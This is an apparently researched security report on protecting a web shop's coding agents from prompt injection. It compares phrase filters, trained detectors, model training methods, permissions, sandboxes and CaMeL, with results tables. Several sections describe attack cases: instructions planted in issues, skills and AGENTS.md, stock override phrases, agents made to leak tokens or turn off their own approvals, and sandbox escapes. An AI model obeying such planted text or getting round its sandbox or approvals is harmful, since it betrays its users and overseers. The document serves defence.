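
Unit 42 attributed 85.2% of the jailbreak methods in its web detections to "social engineering", a category that includes stock phrases. It covers claims of "developer mode", and one of the pages in it simply told the model to ignore all previous instructions. The figure therefore doesn't show that attackers have largely abandoned such phrases for persuasion.

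OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple overrides. This is compatible with Google's finding, because the most common attacks may not be the most effective. A filter could therefore stop a large share of attempts and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

Agent skills are closer to the web shop's situation than web pages are. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted four kinds of suspicious instruction in a sample of 1,218 skills.

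| Kind of instruction | Skills |
|---|---|
| Explicit commands to ignore the user's or system's constraints | 23 |
| Instructions hidden in comments or markup | 31 |
| Orders to send information elsewhere | 18 |
| Subtle steering of the agent's decisions | 26 |

A skill can appear in more than one row, so the 23 with explicit commands could make up 23% to 74% of the affected skills. The study classes these instructions as vulnerabilities, and some may not be deliberate attacks.

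*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from the public collection ClawHub. One began with the heading "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", which OWASP's pattern would match. Another described the agent as an autonomous being and included a script that rewrote the agent's own prompt. But most of the skills adapted older attacks on software packages, where the harm can be entirely in the code, so a phrase filter may find nothing to match.

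The 43 attacks found in hidden GitHub text are a better sample for this question because the researchers did not rely on set phrases to find them. If the shop tested its filter on these attacks, the share caught would give a rough answer. If the filter caught half, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

### The case for keeping the filter

A phrase filter costs little to run. OpenRouter's is free, and the company says it adds minimal delay. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) calls pattern matching "inherently brittle" against new wording, but recommends it for known attacks because it is precise and almost instant. The bigger drawback is the time people spend on false alarms, which the shop can limit by keeping its patterns narrow.

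The filter's decisions are also easy to explain. It can report which pattern matched, so a maintainer can find the line, see why it matched and correct the pattern if necessary. The same text produces the same result until someone changes the filter.

The best reason to keep a fixed list is that it can stop copied attacks. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defences aimed at the most common templates could have an outsized effect. These templates also last. Of the affected pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. *MalSkillBench* likewise reports that its 703 malicious skills came mostly from a few large campaigns. Once defenders know a campaign's wording, they can add a pattern that stops exact copies the same day, but the attackers can change the wording just as quickly.

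A match can also reveal an attack early. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, and he recommends watching for failed tool calls as a possible sign. The maintainers can use the filter's log in the same way. If the stranger's first issue contains a stock phrase, they can examine the account's other issues, including those that matched nothing.

A phrase list works as an alarm only if somebody reads the alerts and the attacker does not learn from them. An agent that publicly replied to a blocked issue with the name of the matched pattern would help the attacker write an issue that avoids it. The operator should keep the pattern's name in a private log.

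The main danger of keeping the filter is that people trust it too much. David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. OpenRouter does not consider its own screening a security boundary. It says the screening reduces how often known injections reach the model but does not make broad permissions safe. The maintainers should therefore give the agent only the permissions they would give it without a filter.

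## Adding trained detectors and models trained to resist injection

A trained detector is a model that has learned from examples to label text as injection or harmless, so it can flag attacks whose wording isn't on a filter's list. The web shop could run one in the same gateway as its phrase filter. Model makers also train the coding model itself to ignore planted instructions. Both approaches have improved since 2024, but much of the evidence for them comes from tests that give the attacker only one attempt.

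### How a trained detector reaches a decision

To build a detector, a developer collects known injections and harmless texts and labels each one. Most small detectors start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from one of its successors. BERT processes a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next word. The developer adds a final step that computes two numbers from the passage, *a* for "injection" and *b* for "harmless", and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

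```
score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)
```

During training, a program compares each score with the label. The error is −ln(score) for an injection and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless text, so a confident mistake produces a much larger error than a hesitant one. An injection that scores 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to more examples.

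When a trained detector flags a file, the maintainer has only a score to explain why, because nobody has written down what an injection looks like. With a phrase filter, the maintainer could see which pattern matched.

The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that reaches it. The scores in this table are invented.

| Text | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
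| A genuine report of the doubled discount | 0.02 | No | No |
| A planted order worded as one more repair step | 0.41 | No | No |
| A library's setup guide | 0.63 | Yes | No |
| A security advisory that quotes an attack | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| A planted order that begins with an override phrase | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

No threshold separates the two attacks from the three harmless texts. At 0.95, the detector raises no false alarms but misses the reworded instruction. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch that instruction but also flag the harmless setup guide and advisory.

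As with the phrase filter, a detector's alarm is less likely to be a real attack when attacks are rare. A score of 0.9 could mean a 90% chance of an attack in a mixture like the training data, which might be half attacks, but the chance is roughly 0.09% if only one text in 10,000 is an attack. The maintainers should therefore set the threshold by running the detector on their own harmless issues and files, as they did with the phrase filter.

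### Small classifiers and large judges

Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, is typical of the small detectors. Meta's model card describes two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, the larger takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller takes 19.3.

Those 512 tokens are also the most either version can process at once. A 500-line source file, at ten tokens a line, would have to be split into about ten pieces. Each piece adds another chance of a false alarm, as each item in a task does. The detector may also miss an instruction that is split between two pieces unless the pieces overlap.

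The alternative is to ask a large general-purpose model whether the text is meant to divert the agent from the user's request. Such a judge needs no extra training, and its prompt can include much more than the suspicious text. AlignmentCheck, a judge in Meta's LlamaFirewall collection of safeguards, compares an agent's steps with the user's request.

In cases like the instruction to delete a database, neither a small classifier nor the phrase filter can tell a harmless use from an attack by the text alone. A judge that also receives the source and the maintainer's request has a chance of doing so.

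| | Small classifier | Large model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very little computing, often on the company's own machine | A charge for every token, or a large machine |
| Delay | Usually a fraction of a second | Often seconds |
| Context | A short piece of text | The request, the source, the agent's planned step |
| Explanation | A score | A written reason, which may be wrong |

For a shop this small, the delay may matter more than the cost. If an agent reads 50 items during a task, a judge that takes two seconds per item adds 100 seconds, while a classifier that takes a tenth of a second adds five. The shop could use the judge only before the agent runs a command or sends something to an outside address. At those points, the judge also has a specific action to compare with the request.

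However, a judge has to process the planted text, and it is a language model with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that models used to rate other models' output are also open to adversarial inputs. If the judge's prompt contains the whole issue, the stranger who wrote the issue can also address instructions to the judge.

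### Over-defence: false alarms from trigger words

A trained detector learns whatever separates the injections in its training data from the harmless texts. If "ignore" is common in the injections and rare in the harmless texts, the word alone may push a text's score over the threshold. Researchers call this over-defence, and it can make a trained detector behave much like a crude keyword list.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured the problem in *PIGuard* (2025). They built a test set called NotInject from 339 harmless texts. Each contains one, two or three words that are common in injections, with 113 texts for each number. They compared several detectors on NotInject, on other harmless texts and on real injections.

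| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI's detector, second version | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every injection, but it also flagged 336 of the 339 harmless texts in NotInject and almost three quarters of the other harmless texts. These false alarms made it the worst detector for daily use, although it would look like the best to someone who read only the last column.

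PIGuard's better balance comes from an extra round of training. Li and colleagues first trained an ordinary detector and then gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can hardly be an injection, so any word it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write harmless texts containing those words, added the texts to the training data and trained the detector again. This corrects only for single words, so the detector could still wrongly flag a phrase that looks suspicious as a whole, such as "new instructions".

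Even the improved detector flagged about 14% of ordinary harmless texts. At that rate, the shop would get about 700 false alarms from 5,000 items a month, and its maintainers have time for only ten. The shop's own rate could be much higher or lower, because code and issues differ from the texts in this test and a higher threshold would reduce false alarms.

Meta's second version of Prompt Guard was a large improvement on the first. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks in Meta's English test, the new 86-million-parameter version caught 97.5%, and the smaller new version caught 88.7%. Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate is fairer than comparing them at their default thresholds, although a 1% rate would still mean 50 false alarms a month for the shop.

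Before they collect any data, the maintainers can use the vocabulary test as a quick check. They can give a detector single words from their code, such as "override", "system" and "admin", and then harmless lines that contain those words. If the detector flags `@Override` alone, it is unsuitable for a Java project at that threshold.

### Marking outside text as data

A detector can block a text before it reaches the model. Spotlighting lets the text through but changes its appearance, which makes it easier for the model to distinguish outside text from the rest of its input. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in 2024 and described three versions, each of which also instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

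The simplest version puts special markers before and after the outside text. In the second, called datamarking, a chosen character replaces the spaces throughout the text. The start of the stranger's report would then reach the model like this:

```
The^checkout^applies^a^discount^code^twice
```

Datamarking keeps the reminder next to every word, whereas a marker at the top of a long document may be thousands of tokens from a planted instruction. The third version encodes the whole text, for example in Base64, and relies on the model to decode it. Only a capable model can do that without making mistakes in the task.

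In the original experiments, which used ordinary documents, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT models from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on how well the models did their tasks. With source code, the second and third versions cause a problem similar to the damage from OWASP's sanitiser. A model that receives `total^=^total^*^0.9` has to restore the spaces before it can quote the line in an edit.

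Markers around the text avoid this problem, so they suit files better. Datamarking could still help with issues and error reports, as long as the agent can fetch the original when it needs to copy something. Only those who assemble the prompt themselves can use any of these versions, so a team that relies on Copilot's cloud agent can't.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Spotlighting works with an existing model, whereas an instruction hierarchy requires the model's maker to train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over text from tools. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out this method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024).

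The training used two kinds of example. In the first, the lower-ranking instructions agree with the higher ones. A request for a 20-line poem in Spanish might be split up, with the poem requested in the system message and the language and length in later messages. The model learns to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent.

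This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% across the paper's tests. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks, which is some evidence that the model had learned more than a list of attacks. The trained model also refused some harmless requests, which is similar to over-defence in detectors.

Wallace and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that a model should ignore every instruction in text from web pages and tools. A coding agent can't ignore them all, because READMEs and assigned issues contain instructions it should follow. It has to decide which instructions serve the user's request, and it can't do that from a ranking of sources alone.

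Ranking also protects only against text that has a low rank. In Codex, even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would give a planted instruction in AGENTS.md the same weight as the maintainer's request, so the shop has to rely on careful review of changes to that file.

### Training on separated prompts and data

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, comes closer to the parameterised query that Willison had hoped for. A program outside the model puts the developer's instruction and the outside text in separate fields, divided by reserved markers. It deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text, so an attacker cannot insert a genuine one.

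The model must then learn to treat the fields differently. The researchers inserted a second, unrelated instruction into the data field of some ordinary training examples, but kept the answer to the first instruction as the correct one. After enough of these examples, the model tends to follow instructions only from the instruction field.

The same group went on to build SecAlign, which trains on pairs of answers. For an input with a planted instruction, the good answer does what the user asked and the bad answer does what the planted text asked. Training then minimises:

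```
loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(P(good) / P₀(good)) − ln(P(bad) / P₀(bad)) ] )
```

*P* is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and *P₀* is that probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely than before training. StruQ's training only raises the probability of the good answer, while SecAlign's also directly penalizes the bad one.

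In their developers' tests, StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of simple, hand-made attacks to around zero. SecAlign also kept the success rate of attacks optimised by a program below 15%, while StruQ did considerably worse. Meta SecAlign, a 2025 version with openly released models, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the standard attacks in AgentDojo, which tests agents that handle email, messages, bookings and payments.

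StruQ enforces one part of the boundary with a program outside the model, which prevents the stranger from writing a reserved marker. The other part depends on behavior the model learned in training, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its marker. CaMeL instead enforces the separation in ordinary code outside the model. Both training methods also require access to the model's parameters, so the web shop could use them only with an open model, not with one it rents from Anthropic or OpenAI.

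### Results against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Most of the results above come from fixed sets of attacks, or from automatic methods that nobody had adapted to the defence being tested. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a much harder test of twelve defences, including nearly all of those described here.

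For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they expected to work best. A program generated an attack, checked the result, revised the text and tried again, with ample computing power. They also held a public competition with more than 500 participants. Ten of the defences concern prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Outcome against automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
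| Protect AI | Small trained detector | More than 90% succeeded |
| Prompt Guard | Small trained detector | More than 90% succeeded |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | More than 90% succeeded |
| PIGuard | Small trained detector | 71% succeeded |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | More than 95% succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | More than 95% succeeded |
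| StruQ | Trains on separate fields | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on pairs of answers | 96% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76% succeeded, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded against them at least 96% of the time.

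The same researchers had measured far lower success rates with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Against Meta SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. A low rate on a published set of attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who can revise.

Several conditions favoured the attackers. The program that attacked the detectors received each detector's score and decision, which the stranger would not see. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they set no tight limit on computing. The tests differed between defences, so the table does not rank them. None of the tests involved coding, and AgentDojo's office tasks are only a rough guide to an agent that edits a checkout page.

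The competition results partly answer that objection. Participants had only limited information and feedback, yet they produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 69 against MELON, and 123 against the detectors under the strictest setting. These counts don't show how many attempts failed. On a selected group of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

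PIGuard's 71% is still high, but noticeably lower than the other three. Its training against trigger words may have helped by making it rely less on vocabulary, although the study did not test this. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful texts were neither obviously harmful nor clearly attempts to override the user. A detector could catch such texts only by also flagging many more harmless ones, and the detectors already had higher false positive rates than the other defences.

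Adding more detectors did not solve the problem either, since attacks got past several at once. The researchers still consider detectors "useful—but limited" because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. That is a reasonable case for the web shop to run a detector on issues and error reports and keep its scores in the private log. Keeping the scores secret helps less if anyone can download the detector.

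### What developers report about newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since kept training their models against injection, and they publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. A percentage from a system card is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether the developer's added safeguards, such as a detector that screens the model's input, were switched on.

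Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how much both can matter. VentureBeat gives these results from its system card.

| Where the agent worked | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
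| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | On | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The attackers needed far more, so attacks must have been much harder in some situations than in others. The single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to calculate a model's resistance to a persistent attacker. The coding result is excellent by comparison, but no successes in 200 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

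Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026. According to a consultancy's summary of the system card (Digital Applied, 2026), adaptive attacks on coding had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, and it is unclear from the headline figure whether safeguards were on.

A figure like 0.41% can mean two very different things. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model held out almost everywhere. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed about 56% of the time:

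```
1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 0.56
```

A buyer should check the definition in the system card before comparing two products. The improvement over Opus 4.8 holds under either reading, provided the card measured both models the same way.

Anthropic describes the change in 2026 more modestly. In its June card, it rates Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for selected organisations, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents. Mythos 5 scored between those two models on coding safety tests. It also had the best result until then on an injection test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security.

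Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards, so the results describe the model alone. Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting text planted by an outsider and refusing a harmful request from the user are separate abilities, and a good score for one is not evidence of the other.

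OpenAI's results show a similar gap between settings. GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, had a robustness score of 0.910 when it called functions and a perfect 1.000 when it used connectors to outside services. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven attacks succeeded on function calls, which coding agents depend on heavily.

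OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but a buyer also needs to know the attack success rate, the number of attempts it is based on, and the kind of attack tested. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, an older model, against known injection attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed how little such a test can reveal about resistance to new ones.

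These figures all predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the shop should not assume they apply to those models. Anthropic's newest card has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and a maintainer considering Fable 5.2 should start there. The card covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

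Which rows of such a report are relevant depends on how the agent works as well as what it produces. If the shop's coding agent opens the finished checkout in a browser and clicks through it, the maintainers should also check the figures for graphical interfaces, where Opus 4.6 did far worse.

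## Limiting what the system can do and checking the code it writes

The people protecting a model should plan for some injections to succeed, however well it resists them. An ordinary program carries out the model's tool calls, and it can refuse any that aren't allowed by a list of permissions the model can't edit. Misleading the model then doesn't get a forbidden call through. For example, if the account the model uses has no right to delete orders, the database will reject a deletion even if a customer's delivery note has misled the model into requesting one.

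### The privileges of whoever wrote the text

David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". To judge a system that breaks the rule, he suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

The stranger can already copy the web shop's public code on GitHub, change the copy and open a pull request. If an agent that reads the stranger's issue can do only these things, an injection gains the stranger little, except that a maintainer may trust the agent's work more than a stranger's. The agent that reads error reports on a maintainer's laptop is much further from following the rule, because anyone can submit a report and the people who do have no rights on the laptop. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent this agent from doing anything there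 once it had read a report.

Most teams will only approximate the rule, because an agent with a stranger's privileges can't do much of a maintainer's work. They can still remove privileges a task doesn't need, which is called least privilege.

### Limits on the web shop's agents

The maintainers can begin by giving each agent its own credentials. The repair agent gets a GitHub token for the shop's repository only, with a rule that keeps it from changing the main branch. If a planted command makes the agent look for keys, the token it finds is of limited use. The log also shows the agent's actions under its own name. Somebody has to set up and renew the tokens, and a maintainer must take over any step the tokens don't allow.

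Giving the agent separate credentials does not limit what it can do if it can also reach the maintainer's. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security point out that source code, server keys, cloud tokens and logged-in browser sessions are often close together on a developer's machine.

Read-only access suits the reporting tool, which turns managers' questions into database queries. An administrator could create a view, a restricted window onto the data, that leaves out names, addresses and delivery notes, and allow the tool to read nothing else:

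```sql
GRANT SELECT ON order_totals TO reporting_tool;
```

If the account has no other rights, it can't delete an order or look up an address, whatever query the model writes. This restriction also stops managers from asking about individual customers, and one of them may eventually request an extra column. If an administrator adds the addresses to the view, the tool will keep working and nothing will warn anyone that the addresses are no longer protected. The repair agent can't be read-only because it has to change code, but the agent that sorts issues only needs to read them and set labels.

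In a sandbox, the operating system or a separate virtual machine lets a program use only specified files and resources. Sandboxes are most useful for tests, which run before anybody has read their code. If the sandbox contains only the project, a harmful test could ruin the project's files, which the maintainers can restore from GitHub, but it couldn't reach a maintainer's home folder. Some builds will fail until somebody adds a missing tool to the sandbox, and a harmful command could use each added tool too.

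Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also suggest replacing general commands with narrower ones. The Unix command `find` can run another program on every file it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a search tool without that ability.

A sandbox does not protect against insecure code that the agent writes into the project. After a maintainer merges the change, the code runs on the shop's server with the server's permissions.

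Restricting an agent's network access limits what an attacker can steal. GitHub's tester got Copilot to send an access token to an outside website. A sandbox that could contact only GitHub, the package registry and the model's server would have blocked the transfer. It would also have kept the agent from reading most online documentation, so developers would have to keep adding sites to the allowed list. The restriction can fail if the address check is faulty, as VS Code's was, or if the attacker uses a site the agent is allowed to contact. For example, an agent that can push commits to a public repository can publish a password in a commit.

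Settings files need a separate rule because many of them are inside the project, where the agent has to write. Making them read-only blocks the method used in CVE-2025-53773, in which Copilot turned off its own approvals. A maintainer then has to make legitimate changes to these files by hand. A list of protected files will probably miss some, so listing the folders where the agent may write is safer.

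Requiring approval for risky commands lets a person judge whether a command fits the task, which a list of permissions can't do. But every request interrupts the developer, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. They also describe harm that approval requests wouldn't reveal. An agent could add a line that imports a malicious package without installing it, and the developer might install the package when the program fails to start. The shop could let the agent run tests freely inside the sandbox and ask for approval only when a command needs something outside it, so the maintainers would see few enough requests to read each one.

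### CapScope: permissions for each agent

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested least privilege on coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String*. Their system, CapScope, is for setups in which one agent coordinates several others. In the experiments, the coordinator passed work to a runner that ran the failing tests, a patcher that changed the code and a verifier that reran the tests.

CapScope sets permissions before any agent reads a file. A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and makes it a fixed upper limit on permissions. When the coordinator delegates a step to an agent, that agent gets only some of the permissions within that limit, and a program checks each of the agent's tool calls against them.

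Suppose a poisoned test prints an official-looking note with an instruction to replace the signing key in a source file. The runner reads the note, but it may only read files and run tests, so the program blocks the edit. The patcher could make the edit but doesn't need to read the test's output. If one set of permissions covered the whole task, the agent that read the note could also make the edit, because the repair requires both running tests and changing source files.

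The researchers planted injections in five small Python projects, each with one fault to repair. The injected instructions were for ordinary actions that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. The researchers ran each of four arrangements 75 times.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
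| Fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as password files and `sudo`, while the injected instructions involved everyday operations. A list of override phrases fails for much the same reason.

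With CapScope, the model still generated requests for the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the action ran in only three because a program blocked the other requests. CapScope did little to make the model itself harder to mislead.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to permissions that were broader than a step required, or that the system granted after planted text had influenced the coordinator's instructions.

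CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because the model often repeated a request after a refusal. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the average, while the median was 208 seconds. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction left out permission to change the source code. The test used one model, qwen3.5-flash, and small repairs, so the overhead could be higher for work that touches many files.

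CapScope also needs a sandbox, because permission to run `pytest`, a common test program for Python, also lets the system run whatever code is in the project's tests.

### The sandbox findings of July 2026

Sandboxes can also have faults. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues published seven ways to get past the limits of Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or treated it as safe, without the agent breaking the sandbox itself. The researchers group the causes into four kinds.

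| Cause | Products affected | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete | Antigravity | Deny everything by default and allow what the agent needs |
| A program outside the sandbox ran project files that the agent could edit | Cursor, Antigravity | Treat such files as sensitive and ask before the agent changes them |
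| A list of safe commands considered the command's name but not its options | Codex | Check the whole command and its possible effects |
| The agent could send work to a background program with wider privileges | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Block access to such programs unless a task requires it |

The background program was Docker, which developers use to run software in isolated containers. Anything that can send commands to Docker can do much of what Docker can do, so a sandbox has to restrict the agent's access to Docker as well as to files.

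The makers fixed the flaws in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their rating because it judged the flaws hard to exploit. A sandbox flaw matters when an injection has already succeeded, although Google's judgment may be right for a single attack.

Cohen and colleagues would have a buyer ask which files the agent can write, which programs outside the sandbox trust those files, and which commands skip approval. A buyer learns little from knowing only that a product has a sandbox. The web shop can also test the agent's limits without any injection. A maintainer can openly ask the agent to create a harmless file outside the project, contact a test address and edit a protected setting. If the agent succeeds at any of these, that limit is faulty.

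### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The limits described so far leave one model reading both the user's request and the outside text. CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it extends his 2023 "dual LLM" proposal.

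Suppose a maintainer of the web shop asks an assistant to write to the customer behind the latest error report and say that a repair is under way. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. A privileged model receives the maintainer's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the error report. The privileged model never receives the report's contents.
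3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns the customer's email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, an ordinary Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call.

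The program from the first step might look like this:

```python
report = get_latest_error_report()
address = quarantined_model(
    "Find the customer's email address", report, output=EmailAddress
)
send_email(to=address, body="We are repairing the fault you reported.")
```

An instruction planted in the report can't add a line to this program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the report. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's original design had this weakness. In CaMeL, tags let the policy detect that the address came from an untrusted report and ask the maintainer before sending anything.

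Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that each policy applies to one tool call at a time, which makes it difficult to express a rule about the whole task, such as "run the tests before opening a pull request". Their extension checks the program against such rules before the program runs, and requests a new one from the privileged model if it finds a violation. Because the extension simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

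### CaMeL's results and the tasks it loses

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports results for CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, the test of office agents. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter that the researchers used to connect CaMeL to the test may have affected its score, and they had less reason to get the best results from a rival defence than from their own.

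The perfect result deserves more confidence than the same result from a detector would, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports the principle with a proof that, in a simplified programming language, changing data labelled as untrusted cannot alter any value that passes a test for trusted data. A real system also needs correct labels, sensible policies and an interpreter without faults.

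CaMeL has the most trouble with tasks whose steps depend on text that nobody has read yet, such as "Fix the fault in this issue." The privileged model can't read the issue or the checkout code, so it doesn't know which file to change. Its program would have to cover every possibility, and the number of possibilities grows quickly in open-ended work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. In one version, the average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Program repairs are similarly hard to plan, because each failed test can change the next step.

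Someone also has to write and update the policies. If the policies are too strict, the user gets constant requests for approval, and Willison worries that people will start approving everything.

In coding systems that divide work among several agents, an injected instruction can also come to be treated as trusted when one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

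Their remedy is to send instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% may understate the risk, because an attacker who knows about the design gap exploited in the attack on the three agents can target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

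Other designs try to keep the guarantee without a fixed plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to reject programs that combine data in forbidden ways. The agent can choose its steps as it goes, and it completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. Only one attack counted as a success, which is debatable because the agent booked the hotel the user had chosen but quoted a review that recommended another. These were still office tasks, so the results give little evidence about whether the approach would suit a large repair.

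### Design patterns for coding work

Since no known design makes a general-purpose agent safe, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for particular jobs. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns based on this principle, and four fit smaller jobs in the web shop well.

| Pattern | Use in the web shop | What an injection could still do |
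|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model chooses one label for a new issue from a fixed list and does nothing else | Get the wrong label |
| Plan, then execute | A model writes the database query before it reads any customer's text, and no further queries are possible | Distort the summary of the results |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each issue and answers whether it concerns the checkout, and an ordinary program counts the answers | Change the answer for its own issue |
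| Dual model with strict formatting | A model without tools reduces a library's documentation to function names and arguments | Supply a wrong name or argument |

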